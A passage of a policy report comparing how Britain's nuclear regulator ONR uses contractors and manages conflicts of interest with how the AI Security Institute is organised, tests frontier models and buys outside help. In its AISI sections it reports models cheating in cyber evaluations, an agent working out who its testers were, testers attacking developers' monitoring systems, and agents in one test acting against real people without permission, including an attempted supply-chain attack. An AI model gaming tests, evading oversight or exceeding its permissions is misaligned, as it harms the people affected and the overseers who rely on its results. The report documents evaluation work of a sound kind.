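ONR used contractors more heavily under the previous framework. From November 2018 to January 2022 it placed 74 orders worth £12.7 million with VAT, according to ONR (2022). That is about £3.9 million a year, compared with £2.7 million a year under the 2022 framework. Inspectors may have taken on some of the work, since ONR's staff costs grew over much the same period. Fewer design assessments could also explain the drop, and we can't separate the two causes from the totals alone.

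### Why ONR underspent by £4.4 million

ONR budgeted £8.0 million for technical support in 2025/26, more than three times what it had spent the year before. It actually spent £3.6 million. The £4.4 million difference was by far the largest item in its underspend for the year.

In its accounts, ONR attributed the gap to the timing of design assessments, the kind of advice they turned out to need, and the use of its own staff instead of contractors. It did not say how much of the gap was due to each. The energy department had asked ONR to assess Westinghouse's AP300 reactor, but the assessment never started because the company had not confirmed a start date. Any money ONR had set aside for contractors on that project would have gone unspent whether or not inspectors were available.

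ONR spent £0.7 million less on staff than it had budgeted, mainly because it reduced its workforce sooner than planned. This suggests a limit to how much of the contractors' work moved in-house. To take over a large amount of it, inspectors would probably have needed spare time or had to put off other work. Delays and smaller requirements may therefore explain more of the £4.4 million than staff doing contractors' work does.

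ONR judged that the underspend had little effect on its assessments. The timetable supports this, since ONR published the step 2 statements on the GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec reactors during the year, and the Rolls-Royce assessment went on as expected. But meeting a deadline is weak evidence that an assessment was thorough. If an inspector decides not to order an independent calculation, the report still comes out on time, and a mistake the calculation would have caught may go unnoticed for years.

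The work ONR expected may still arrive, but later. In September 2026 the energy department directed the regulators to begin assessing X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). ONR had already held six workshops with the company and started a preliminary review of one topic, planned with the American and Canadian regulators. The three designs for which ONR has recently hired contractors are all water-cooled, so assessing the Xe-100 could require different contractors as well as more of them.

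### When a contractor costs less than an employee

Framework suppliers charge by the day, at rates that depend on the person's grade and on the lot. The average rates under the 2022 version, with VAT, were:

| Grade | Reactor physics (Lot 1) | Civil engineering (Lot 2) | Specialist engineering (Lot 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest rate) | £430 | £383 | £562 |
| 4 | £917 | £947 | £1,248 |
| 7 (highest rate) | £1,327 | £1,720 | £1,918 |

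Grade 4 rates for reactor physics were almost the same as under the 2018 version, when they averaged £914. The later grade 4 rate for specialist engineering (Lot 3) was 38% higher than the 2018 average of £907, which also covered civil engineering because the two were then in a single lot. Splitting the lot and changing suppliers may explain part of the increase.

An employee costs ONR the same whether there is work to do or not, whereas ONR pays a contractor only for the days it orders. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how many days of work there are. ONR's average staff cost in 2025/26 was:

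£76.5 million ÷ 658 full-time equivalents = about £116,000 a year

Dividing this by the exact Lot 3 rate for grade 4 gives the break-even point:

£116,000 ÷ £1,247.82 a day = about 93 days a year

If ONR needs a specialist for 60 days a year, a contractor costs about £75,000 and an employee £116,000. If it needs one for 150 days, the contractor costs about £187,000 and the employee still costs £116,000. An employee who works 220 days a year costs about £530 a day, less than half the contractor's rate, but ONR saves money only if it can keep the person busy.

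The figure of 93 days changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the calculation | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 93 days |
| ONR can reclaim the VAT | 112 days |
| Each employee also costs £31,000 in offices, IT, travel and other running costs | 118 days |
| The contractor is a grade 4 reactor physicist | 127 days |
| The contractor is a grade 7 specialist engineer | 61 days |

The £31,000 is ONR's spending on these items divided by its number of staff. It probably overstates the saving from having one employee fewer, since ONR would still need most of its offices and computer systems. The average staff cost understates the saving, because it includes administrative staff, and an experienced specialist inspector costs more than £116,000. At £150,000, the break-even point would be 120 days.

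The cyber security specialist on the GE Vernova Hitachi assessment is an example close to the break-even point. The order cost £137,267 before VAT for a year, about £21,000 more than an average employee, but ONR had nothing more to pay when the assessment ended. If ONR had recruited someone instead, about two months of pay and pension with no work for that person to do would have cost as much as the £21,000 it saved.

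The same comparison is less clear-cut for the main GRS order. If the order did buy about 2,050 days, employees could have done the work for roughly £1.08 million, nearly £500,000 less than ONR paid. But ONR would have had to recruit four or five reactor analysts, obtain the codes, and find the team other work after the calculations. Eleven months without enough work would have used up the saving. Employing such a team makes sense only if ONR expects detailed design assessments in close succession.

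The calculation leaves out several other costs. ONR has to recruit and train a new employee before they can do a full share of the work, and it may have to pay compensation if it later cuts the post. When ONR uses a contractor, inspectors have to write the specification, attend progress meetings and check the drafts. If every ten days of contract work needed one day of an inspector's time, the break-even point would fall from 93 days to about 89.

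The knowledge that staff build up is harder to price. An employee who spends a year on one reactor can use that experience on the next, and can explain to colleagues why past decisions were made. When a contractor does the work, ONR gets a report, but much of the experience stays with the contractor. ONR often rehires the same firm, though it may not get the same people. Its dependence on a particular firm is greatest in reactor physics, where GRS received 86% of the money under the 2018 framework and 89% under its successor. If GRS withdrew, ONR would lose the institute that has done most of its contracted work on accident calculations since 2018, and its inspectors would have to teach a replacement what they expect.

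## How ONR handles conflicts of interest and keeps the final judgement

Nuclear expertise is scarce, so many of the firms ONR hires also work for the companies it regulates. ONR acknowledges this in the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, which describes how Britain complies with the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

A consultancy that works for both ONR and the companies ONR regulates might review a safety case that it helped to write. It might be lenient with a company whose next contract it hopes to win, or let one reactor designer's secrets reach another. Even an honest engineer may not think to question a method during an ONR review after using it for years on a licensee's behalf.

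### Firms with clients on both sides

According to ACE, a trade body for consulting engineers, Mott MacDonald cited its recent work on Hinkley Point C and on two designs that had been through GDA (the UK HPR1000 and Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor) when it joined the framework in 2022. The firm didn't name its clients, so some of this work may have been for ONR. ONR later paid the firm to study what aircraft impact a reactor should withstand, which matters to every reactor developer.

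By November 2022 Frazer-Nash had supported ONR and its predecessor for over 14 years, and had worked for the nuclear industry for over 30. The American company KBR bought Frazer-Nash in 2021. KBR had joined a 20-year programme of construction projects at Sellafield in 2019.

A supplier's connections can also change during a contract. ESRC traded as Wood when it joined the 2018 framework, and Wood had already advised the nuclear regulator for more than 20 years. Jacobs, another partner in the Sellafield programme, bought Wood's nuclear business in 2020, and ESRC now belongs to Amentum.

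Tractebel is part of Engie, the French energy group whose subsidiary Electrabel has long run Belgium's nuclear power stations. Tractebel has less to gain from a lenient decision in Britain than a firm that works for British licensees, but it may share an operator's view of what is reasonable. None of these connections is evidence that a firm gave ONR biased advice.

### What the contract forbids

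ONR (2020) told campaign groups in a briefing that all suppliers on the 2018 framework had to accept terms on conflicts of interest. The terms, which appear in ONR's *Call Off Contract* with ESRC, are narrow. The supplier may work for other clients unless the work would help ONR's competitors in a way that could harm ONR commercially, or would make the supplier break its contract with ONR, for instance by revealing confidential information.

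A nuclear regulator has no obvious competitors, so the first exception has little effect. The clause doesn't mention licensees or reactor designers, the most likely sources of a conflict. ONR can fill this gap in individual orders, because the supplier must complete any forms ONR requires and special terms override the standard ones.

The rules on confidentiality are stronger. A supplier may share ONR's information only with people who strictly need it, and the contract does not cap the supplier's liability for a breach. But the supplier may reuse techniques, ideas and know-how from the job in its normal business. A consultancy that learns how ONR's inspectors think about earthquakes can therefore use that understanding when it helps a licensee write a safety case.

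This may improve safety cases, since the licensee can deal with likely objections early. It also makes work for ONR worth more to a consultancy than the fee, because licensees will pay for advice on what ONR is likely to accept.

### Declarations and withdrawals

Bidders must tell ONR about any actual or perceived conflict each time they compete for an order. If the conflict is only potential, the bidder uses a form to describe it and propose ways to reduce the risk. ONR may challenge what a bidder declares, including a statement that it has no conflicts. ONR says bidders routinely withdraw when they have a conflict they can't manage.

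As of June 2020, ONR had not refused any contractor because of a conflict. ONR attributed this mainly to its system of declarations and checks. That may be right, since a firm that expects to be refused has little reason to bid. But the record would be the same if firms had failed to declare conflicts, or if ONR had accepted bids it should have refused.

ONR couldn't give figures for how often conflicts stop suppliers from bidding, because suppliers don't have to explain why they haven't bid. Suppliers had told ONR several times that a conflict was the reason. No public figures show how often conflicts arise, either among firms that withdraw or among those that do the work. The list of 40 orders that ONR (2026) released gives suppliers and prices but doesn't mention conflicts.

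Withdrawals leave ONR with fewer firms to choose from. If each supplier in a lot had an independent 40% chance (an invented figure) of being ruled out by a conflict, ONR would have a 35% chance of being left with at most one firm when the lot has three suppliers, as in reactor physics under the 2022 framework. With five suppliers, as in the 2026 version, that chance falls to 9%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a large project may hire several of these firms and give them all conflicts at once.

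Great British Energy – Nuclear (GBE-N), the state-owned company behind the country's small modular reactor programme, publishes detailed rules for its suppliers. GBE-N's *Conflict of Interest Matrix* (2026) marks prohibited combinations of roles in red and uses amber for those a supplier may hold if it can control the risk. GBE-N has moved some combinations from red to amber in its competition for a delivery partner.

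A matrix like this lets suppliers check in advance whether they are eligible, and lets outsiders see when the rules become looser. ONR decides case by case, so it can consider who would actually do the work, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether it treats similar firms alike.

### Separate teams

A supplier with a potential conflict can still win an order if ONR's Conflict of Interest Panel thinks the risk is manageable. The panel has made suppliers separate the people, places or computer systems they use for ONR from those they use for the client that creates the conflict. The supplier has to confirm the arrangements in writing, and ONR records them.

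Separation is most effective against leaks. Engineers are less likely to pass on a reactor designer's data if they share neither files nor an office with the team working for a rival designer. Separation does less to reduce financial pressure, because both teams earn money for the same company, and a manager in charge of both will want to keep both clients.

Under the 2018 contract, ONR can audit these arrangements by inspecting a supplier's records, which the supplier must keep for six years, and interviewing its staff. If ONR finds a breach, the supplier pays for the audit. ONR can also end the contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The 2020 briefing mentions the right to audit but gives no example of ONR using it, which leaves little basis for judging how well separation works in practice.

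Separation depends on who does the work, but ONR marked the standard contract's section for key staff "not applicable". ONR can address this in individual orders, as it did when it required bidders for human factors work to name their people. The government auditors' "limited" assurance for 2025/26 covered ONR's controls in general, so it is a reason for caution about the conflict checks but not evidence that they failed.

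### Telling the dutyholder and the public

ONR also consults dutyholders before it uses a contractor on a particular piece of work. A reactor designer will probably object to a contractor that also works for a rival, because its secrets could reach that rival. It has much less reason to object to a contractor that depends on the designer for business. Consultation therefore protects companies' secrets better than it protects ONR from a lenient reviewer. A company might also use consultation to try to keep out a strict reviewer.

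ONR aims to publish information about its use of contractors promptly. It owns the reports they write and may share them. A consultancy that knows its report could become public has a reason to be careful, because other engineers might notice an obvious omission. This works only if ONR publishes enough for them to check. When ONR cites a contractor's report without publishing it, readers can see that it took advice but can't judge how good the advice was.

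### Advice from abroad

ONR can avoid some conflicts by hiring foreign institutes, although it doesn't list this among its safeguards. GRS, its main supplier in reactor physics, works largely for the German government and so has little need to please British licensees.

Foreign institutes can have conflicts of their own, particularly when a reactor designer sells to several countries. Under guidelines from ETSON, a European network of technical support organisations, an institute that does other kinds of work should organise itself so that competing interests do not influence any expert's opinion. The rule is sensible, but ONR still has to find out whether a particular institute follows it.

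Foreign advice is also less useful for problems peculiar to Britain, such as the ageing of AGR cores.

### Who owns the conclusion

The Energy Act reserves the decision for ONR's staff and inspectors, whatever a contractor advises. In the Rolls-Royce assessment, ONR's civil engineering inspector wrote the report and reached the conclusion, citing Arup's advice. To influence a decision, a biased contractor would have to persuade an inspector and then the colleagues who review the inspector's work.

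This protects ONR better against a contractor's bad argument than against an omission. When Arup advised that Rolls-Royce SMR's six types of ground did not cover all the possible sites, the inspector could check this by comparing the two lists. If a contractor had kept quiet about a weakness, the inspector would have had to find it without help. That would have been hardest in the assessment of aircraft impact, where the inspector relied most on Arup.

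The line between staff and outsiders is less clear for people on loan. ONR accepts secondees and sends its own staff on secondment across the nuclear industry. The Energy Act counts people seconded to ONR as staff, so the Act would not stop someone on loan from a nuclear company from helping to decide a case. ONR would have to prevent this through its own rules.

### What the international standards require

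The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that sets nuclear safety standards, allows regulators to use outside experts. Under its general safety requirements, the regulator remains responsible for its decisions and must have enough in-house expertise to make them. It must also ensure that its advisers have no conflict of interest. If only organisations with a potential conflict can provide the advice, the regulator may use them but must monitor the arrangement and assess the advice carefully.

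GSG-12, a 2018 IAEA guide, says a regulator should have enough staff to decide when it needs outside help, how much it needs and whether the result is good enough. The guide also says the regulator should not delegate responsibility for core functions such as assessment, inspection and enforcement, and that it needs people who can identify research needs, choose suitable experts and evaluate their findings. Similarly, ONR says its research is meant to let inspectors form their judgements confidently, without being too cautious or too optimistic.

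GSG-12 replaced an earlier guide, the IAEA's *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013). British reviewers complained that the earlier guide's draft was too prescriptive about conflicts of interest. They argued that there are often few possible providers, so a regulator should identify and manage conflicts instead of looking for experts who have none. The IAEA's *Table of Resolution* (2011) records that the agency accepted the point.

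ONR now follows the approach that Britain argued for. This is reasonable in a small market, because banning all conflicts could leave ONR without anyone who understands the subject. But it relies on ONR managing conflicts well, and ONR has published little evidence on whether it does.

### What the peer reviews found

The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's arrangements. ONR's *IAEA Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions to the United Kingdom* reports that the 2019 mission made seven recommendations and five suggestions that concerned ONR, and identified one good practice. This was the matrix structure through which ONR assigns specialists to different teams. The reviewers thought it helped ONR with hiring, training and planning, according to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission 2019*.

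The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that the 2019 mission made no findings on how UK regulators worked with advisory bodies and support organisations. The follow-up team closed all the recommendations related to ONR, according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024).

Experienced foreign regulators looked at ONR's use of contractors and didn't ask for changes, which is mildly reassuring. But the follow-up team worked from the UK's self-assessment, supporting documents and interviews, and concentrated on the problems from 2019. It had no outstanding finding on contractors to pursue, so its verdict is weak evidence about whether ONR's conflict checks work.

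The IAEA team was more worried about regulators that were short of experts. HSE wanted nine specialist radiation inspectors but had five, two of them still in training, after six recruitment campaigns. It had decided against using consultants because it thought they would not meet IAEA expectations for the more hazardous work. The team suggested that HSE reconsider. Strict rules on outside experts can do harm if they leave a regulator with too few people to do the work.

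Low pay was a large part of HSE's problem. HSE estimated that its salaries were about 25% below those in the industry and at other regulators, mainly ONR. ONR's freedom to set its own pay has therefore helped it keep expertise in-house, partly to the detriment of HSE, its former parent body.

### Losing the knowledge to judge

Even honest advice is of limited use to a regulator that can't judge it. If ONR buys the same kind of analysis for years, its inspectors get less practice in doing it themselves. When the experienced ones retire, ONR may have nobody left who can spot a poor calculation, and would then need a second contractor to check the first one's work.

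Scotland's environmental regulator, SEPA, fears that if it hires contractors for its core duties, its own staff might leave to earn more as consultants. It avoided hiring them even though more than a quarter of the posts in its radioactive substances unit were vacant in January 2024. ONR is less exposed to this risk because it pays better and loses few staff.

ONR is not close to losing expertise across its specialisms. At the end of 2024 it had 430 inspectors, 61% of its workforce. Each specialism has a list of the knowledge it needs, and ONR regularly assesses its staff against that list to find gaps. ONR has also shown that it can disagree with a contractor, as it did with TÜV SÜD over contaminated land.

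The risk is greater in reactor physics and human factors, where ONR has relied on contractors for years. Rehiring the same company isn't enough to protect ONR. In their comments on the IAEA's draft guide, the British reviewers said that expertise often belongs to individuals rather than their employers, and that a regulator should be free to leave a supplier once those people have gone. ONR has that freedom under the 2018 contract, but it needs inspectors who know the subject well enough to notice if the replacements are weaker.

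### The risk of growing insular

If a regulator relied entirely on its own staff, its inspectors might come to share the same blind spots, because they would train together, apply the same principles and review each other's reports. The long dispute over Hitachi-GE's fuel pool may be an example.

ONR gets some outside experience from new recruits and from exchanging staff with other regulators. Between 2021 and early 2025, 54 people with unusual skills from other sectors qualified as ONR inspectors. Their experience helps only if newcomers feel free to question established practice. Recruits spend their first year of training learning ONR's methods as a group under close supervision, which could make them more consistent but also more alike.

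ONR also commissioned Alliance Manchester Business School to assess its culture. The IAEA's follow-up team praised ONR for seeking this independent and transparent review, according to ONR's *IRRS mission highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). That praise doesn't show that inspectors welcome criticism.

ONR gets regular outside advice from several panels. The chief nuclear inspector's Independent Advisory Panel, set up in 2016, includes people from industry, universities, government and campaign groups. It meets twice a year, so it can question ONR's general approach but has little time for individual safety cases. The panels on natural hazards and graphite work more closely with inspectors on technical questions.

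Efforts to avoid conflicts can make insularity worse, because the people who know most about current practice often work for the industry. The IAEA's guide lets such people join an advisory committee but says they should leave any discussion in which they have a conflict. ONR appears to be stricter with its graphite committee. According to BidSonar, a website that summarises public tenders, the contract for running the committee requires the committee to have no conflicts of interest. Its independence makes it a useful check on EDF's arguments, but in such a small field the rule excludes some of the few people qualified to join.

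## How the AI Security Institute is organised and what it buys from outside

AISI also depends on scarce experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it examines, but it employs most of them itself. It is a directorate of a government department, so it has no separate legal existence, and no Act of Parliament sets out its purposes or powers. It tests AI models, researches ways to make them safer and advises governments, but it does not license anyone.

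### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, which a small number of companies develop. The government called the taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. In November 2023 it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, launched at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

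The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments need their own technical expertise in a field this new and fast-moving. The government wanted to understand the models before deciding how to regulate AI, so it set up AISI to inform a future system of regulation, not to run one.

AISI's research still covers whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them and how they influence their users, although the change from "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 suggests a narrower concern with crime and national security. AISI also published plans that year to track criminal misuse of AI.

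In May 2024, the AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco and had just over 30 technical researchers. Two years later it had more than 100.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI moved with it. The government's page *AI Security Institute* now places AISI in the Cabinet Office, although AISI's own website still carried DSIT's name at the end of November.

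The government moved the whole of AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office without needing legislation, whereas ONR remained the same corporation when its sponsor changed ten days later. The Cabinet Office leads on getting the civil service to adopt AI, so AISI's parent department promotes the technology that AISI tests, as DSIT did.

### Who directs it

AISI has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In mid-2026 the chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and the advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

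Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role that included political and strategic advice. This arrangement put technical findings in front of ministers quickly but left little distance between the findings and the ministers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce. The new taskforce is a policy unit and has no connection with the taskforce of 2023.

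AISI's technical leaders have worked at AI companies. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the directors' most prominent advice so far. They warned, while stressing how uncertain they were, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon. The episode is good evidence that AISI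 can give a prime minister alarming advice, but weaker evidence that the public would see advice a prime minister disliked, because Burnham wanted this letter published.

### Money and staff

AISI publishes a few large figures about its resources, which measure different things:

| Resource | Published figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £66 million per financial year | How AISI divides it between staff, contracts, grants and computing |
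| Technical staff | More than 100 | How many people work in policy, operations and strategy |
| Computing | Priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion | How much of the capacity AISI uses |
| Grants | More than £15 million | The number of years, and whether the money all comes from the £66 million |

The AI Security Institute gives no total headcount alongside its number of technical staff, so these figures don't show what share of its staff is technical. They do suggest that most of the budget goes on other staff, computing, contracts and grants, unless the technical team is much larger than 100. If 100 specialists each cost as much as ONR's average employee, about £116,000 a year, they would cost £11.6 million, or 18% of the £66 million budget. At £200,000 each, the share would be 30%.

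Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI pays less than the private sector, but they think it has been very good at bringing technical talent into government. Early access to unreleased models is probably part of the attraction, since few other employers outside the AI companies can offer it.

The 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not specify how much of this, if any, would go to AISI.

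DSIT (2026) published its accounts for the year to March 2026 eight days before the government announced the break-up. The Cabinet Office will probably account for AISI from now on, so anyone comparing AISI's spending over time will have to use both departments' accounts.

### Agreeing access

Testing usually starts with an agreement between AISI and a developer. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

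The developer then gives AISI access to a model, often before the public can use it. In late 2025, for instance, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would act against its users' intentions. Developers sometimes also give AISI access to their internal safeguards, and its testers have tried to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies run on their own models.

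A model can change while AISI is testing it, because developers keep training and adjusting it, so each result applies to one version and AISI depends on the developer to provide the next. AISI reported that after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release, it received a newer version that did better on cyber tasks and completed both of AISI's simulated attacks.

### Designing the tasks

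AISI designs most of its tests and the software that runs them. Its main program, Inspect, sets tasks for a model, gives it access to tools and scores the results. AISI made Inspect public in April 2024, and other organisations now use it.

The institute's cyber tests come in two main types. Short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills, without help, to complete a long series of steps in a simulated computer network.

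To measure progress on short tasks, AISI looks at how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out what length of task a model can complete reliably. AISI warns that this is an inexact guide to performance, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and can easily complete some that people find hard.

In December 2025 the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The AI minister told Parliament that by May 2026 AISI's estimate was five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.3. A test that is too hard for every model can become too easy within months, so AISI needs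 people who can keep building new tests.

### Running the test

AISI runs each test repeatedly because an AI model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps can show partial progress in attempts that a pass-or-fail score would record only as failures.

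AISI also has to decide how long to let a model work. It sets the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and in this test allowed up to 100 million per attempt. AISI has found that models can do more with higher limits, so a low limit would save money but could make a dangerous model look safe.

The score alone may also mislead because models can cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Its staff therefore read transcripts of what a model did. They have written software to help, since a long attempt produces far more text than a person can comfortably check.

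Models can also work out who is testing them. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) inside a closed test environment. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's first attempts to prevent this. A model that can identify its tester might behave differently than it would for a customer.

### Telling the developer and the public

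AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before many people use the model. In March, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities and that it recommends ways to reduce risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that testing before release found dozens. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

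AISI publishes some results in short articles and technical papers, and it summarised two years of testing in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It has to leave out some details, because a full account of how a model broke through a defence could help criminals do the same. Outsiders can therefore see AISI's scores and many of its methods, but must take some of the supporting evidence on trust.

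### The December 2026 test

AISI published a striking cyber result on 1 December 2026. After Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one the designers had not intended.

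AISI tested three models from OpenAI:

| Model | Completed attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All failed | 0 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

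Although 12 attempts is a small sample, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. A model with a 78% chance of success in each independent attempt would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78 to the power of 12).

Three conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The versions available to the public have safeguards that should block many such requests.
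- The network had no security team watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a head start.

Switching off the safeguards made sense because AISI wanted to know what the models could do, and safeguards can fail, or a thief could steal a model and remove them. The setup mistake is harder to assess. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures would mean that the mistake alone wasn't enough to make the network easy. But those failures don't show how often the two newer models would have succeeded without the mistake.

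The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. This is fair, because the institute had seen the first model finish a much easier range only eight months earlier. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models.

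Even if each of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts had cost ten times as much as the quickest, the computing would have come to only $6,000. AISI's main expense in a test like this is probably the people who design the network and interpret the results.

### When a test escaped

Testing AI for dangerous abilities can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's permission. AISI itself discovered the incident and published a report on it. Narayan included the incident in a statement to Parliament on 7 September, along with incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

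AISI described its security changes on 1 October and admitted that work remained. Later that month it published an analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets victims through software they rely on. AISI deserves credit for this openness, but it was investigating its own mistake in a field where few other public bodies have the expertise to check its account.

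### What AISI buys

AISI uses outside specialists even for its central work. In 2025 its department, DSIT, advertised for a partner to help with research and evaluations, in a notice titled *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Cyber attacks and models' ability to act on their own are two of AISI's main testing subjects, so the partner would contribute to the same kind of work as AISI's own staff.

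Security companies also contribute to the tests. AISI worked with one of them, Irregular, on a study of how larger token budgets raise a model's success rate. According to the website SOURCE // NEWS, Irregular and another company, Crystal Peak Security, helped develop advanced tasks for a set of 95 short cyber tests. This makes sense if the companies know about flaws and techniques that AISI's staff haven't worked with, but AISI's scores then partly reflect what a few companies consider difficult.

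AISI has also bought ideas and opinion research. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new ways to test dangerous capabilities and for software that helps models act as agents. A bounty suits a new field, where a student or small firm might think of a test that AISI had missed, because a large contract would favour established suppliers. AISI also paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

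Most of the outside spending that AISI publicises is on grants. A contractor delivers work that AISI has specified, but a grant pays researchers to pursue a project of their own, so AISI has less control over the result. There have been two main programmes:

| Programme | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety | 20, announced in April 2025 | Up to £200,000 each |
| The Alignment Project | 60, announced in February 2026 | £27 million in total, including money from partners |

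The first programme is for research on how society can cope with AI, and cost at most £4 million. The second is for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. If all of its £27 million went to the first 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each.

AISI also gets help it doesn't buy, so the £66 million understates the resources behind its work. The NCSC advises it, and it has tested models jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. It also has agreements with bodies in several other countries, including Australia and Germany. Its priority access to public supercomputers may be worth a great deal, but the £1.5 billion is the value of the entire national programmes, of which AISI gets only a share.

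### How much of the budget goes outside

The published figures don't allow a sound estimate of how much of AISI's budget goes to outsiders. If it paid £15 million in grants evenly over three years, the grants would take £5 million a year, or about 8% of its funding. If it paid the full £15 million in one year, the share would be 23%. Both percentages assume that AISI provided all the money, although partners contribute to the Alignment Project. They also leave out contracts, which could be larger than the grants.

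AISI would need to publish its yearly spending on contracts, grants and computing, alongside its staff costs, for readers to calculate the share that goes outside. Its work is better documented than its spending. AISI's staff build the ranges, maintain the testing software and write most of the reports, while outsiders supply particular tasks, joint studies and longer-term research.

### What AISI cannot compel

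AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and relies on developers' goodwill. It also cannot order a developer to fix a weakness, delay a release or let inspectors into a laboratory. In a statement on 30 November, Burnham kept to the same approach, asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

AISI can test open-weight models on its own computers without their developers' cooperation, because the files needed to run them are public. In 2026 it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

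If the developer of a closed model refused access, AISI could still test the model after its release, as an ordinary customer. The safeguards would then be on, so the results could seriously understate what the model can do. AISI would also lose the chance to report weaknesses before the public could exploit them. The December test would have been far less informative under those conditions.

A company that cooperates can still limit what others learn. The MP Liam Byrne pointed out while questioning Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published assessment (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That evaluator was not AISI, but AISI's access also depends on what a company is willing to reveal.

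Since 2024 AISI has studied how AI developers could use safety cases like those that ONR requires from nuclear licensees. One of its templates is for arguing that a model is safe because it cannot carry out cyber attacks. After the December test, OpenAI could hardly make that argument about GPT-6.2 Astra and would have to base its case on safeguards instead. But no British law requires OpenAI to submit a safety case to AISI.

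### Proposals for legislation

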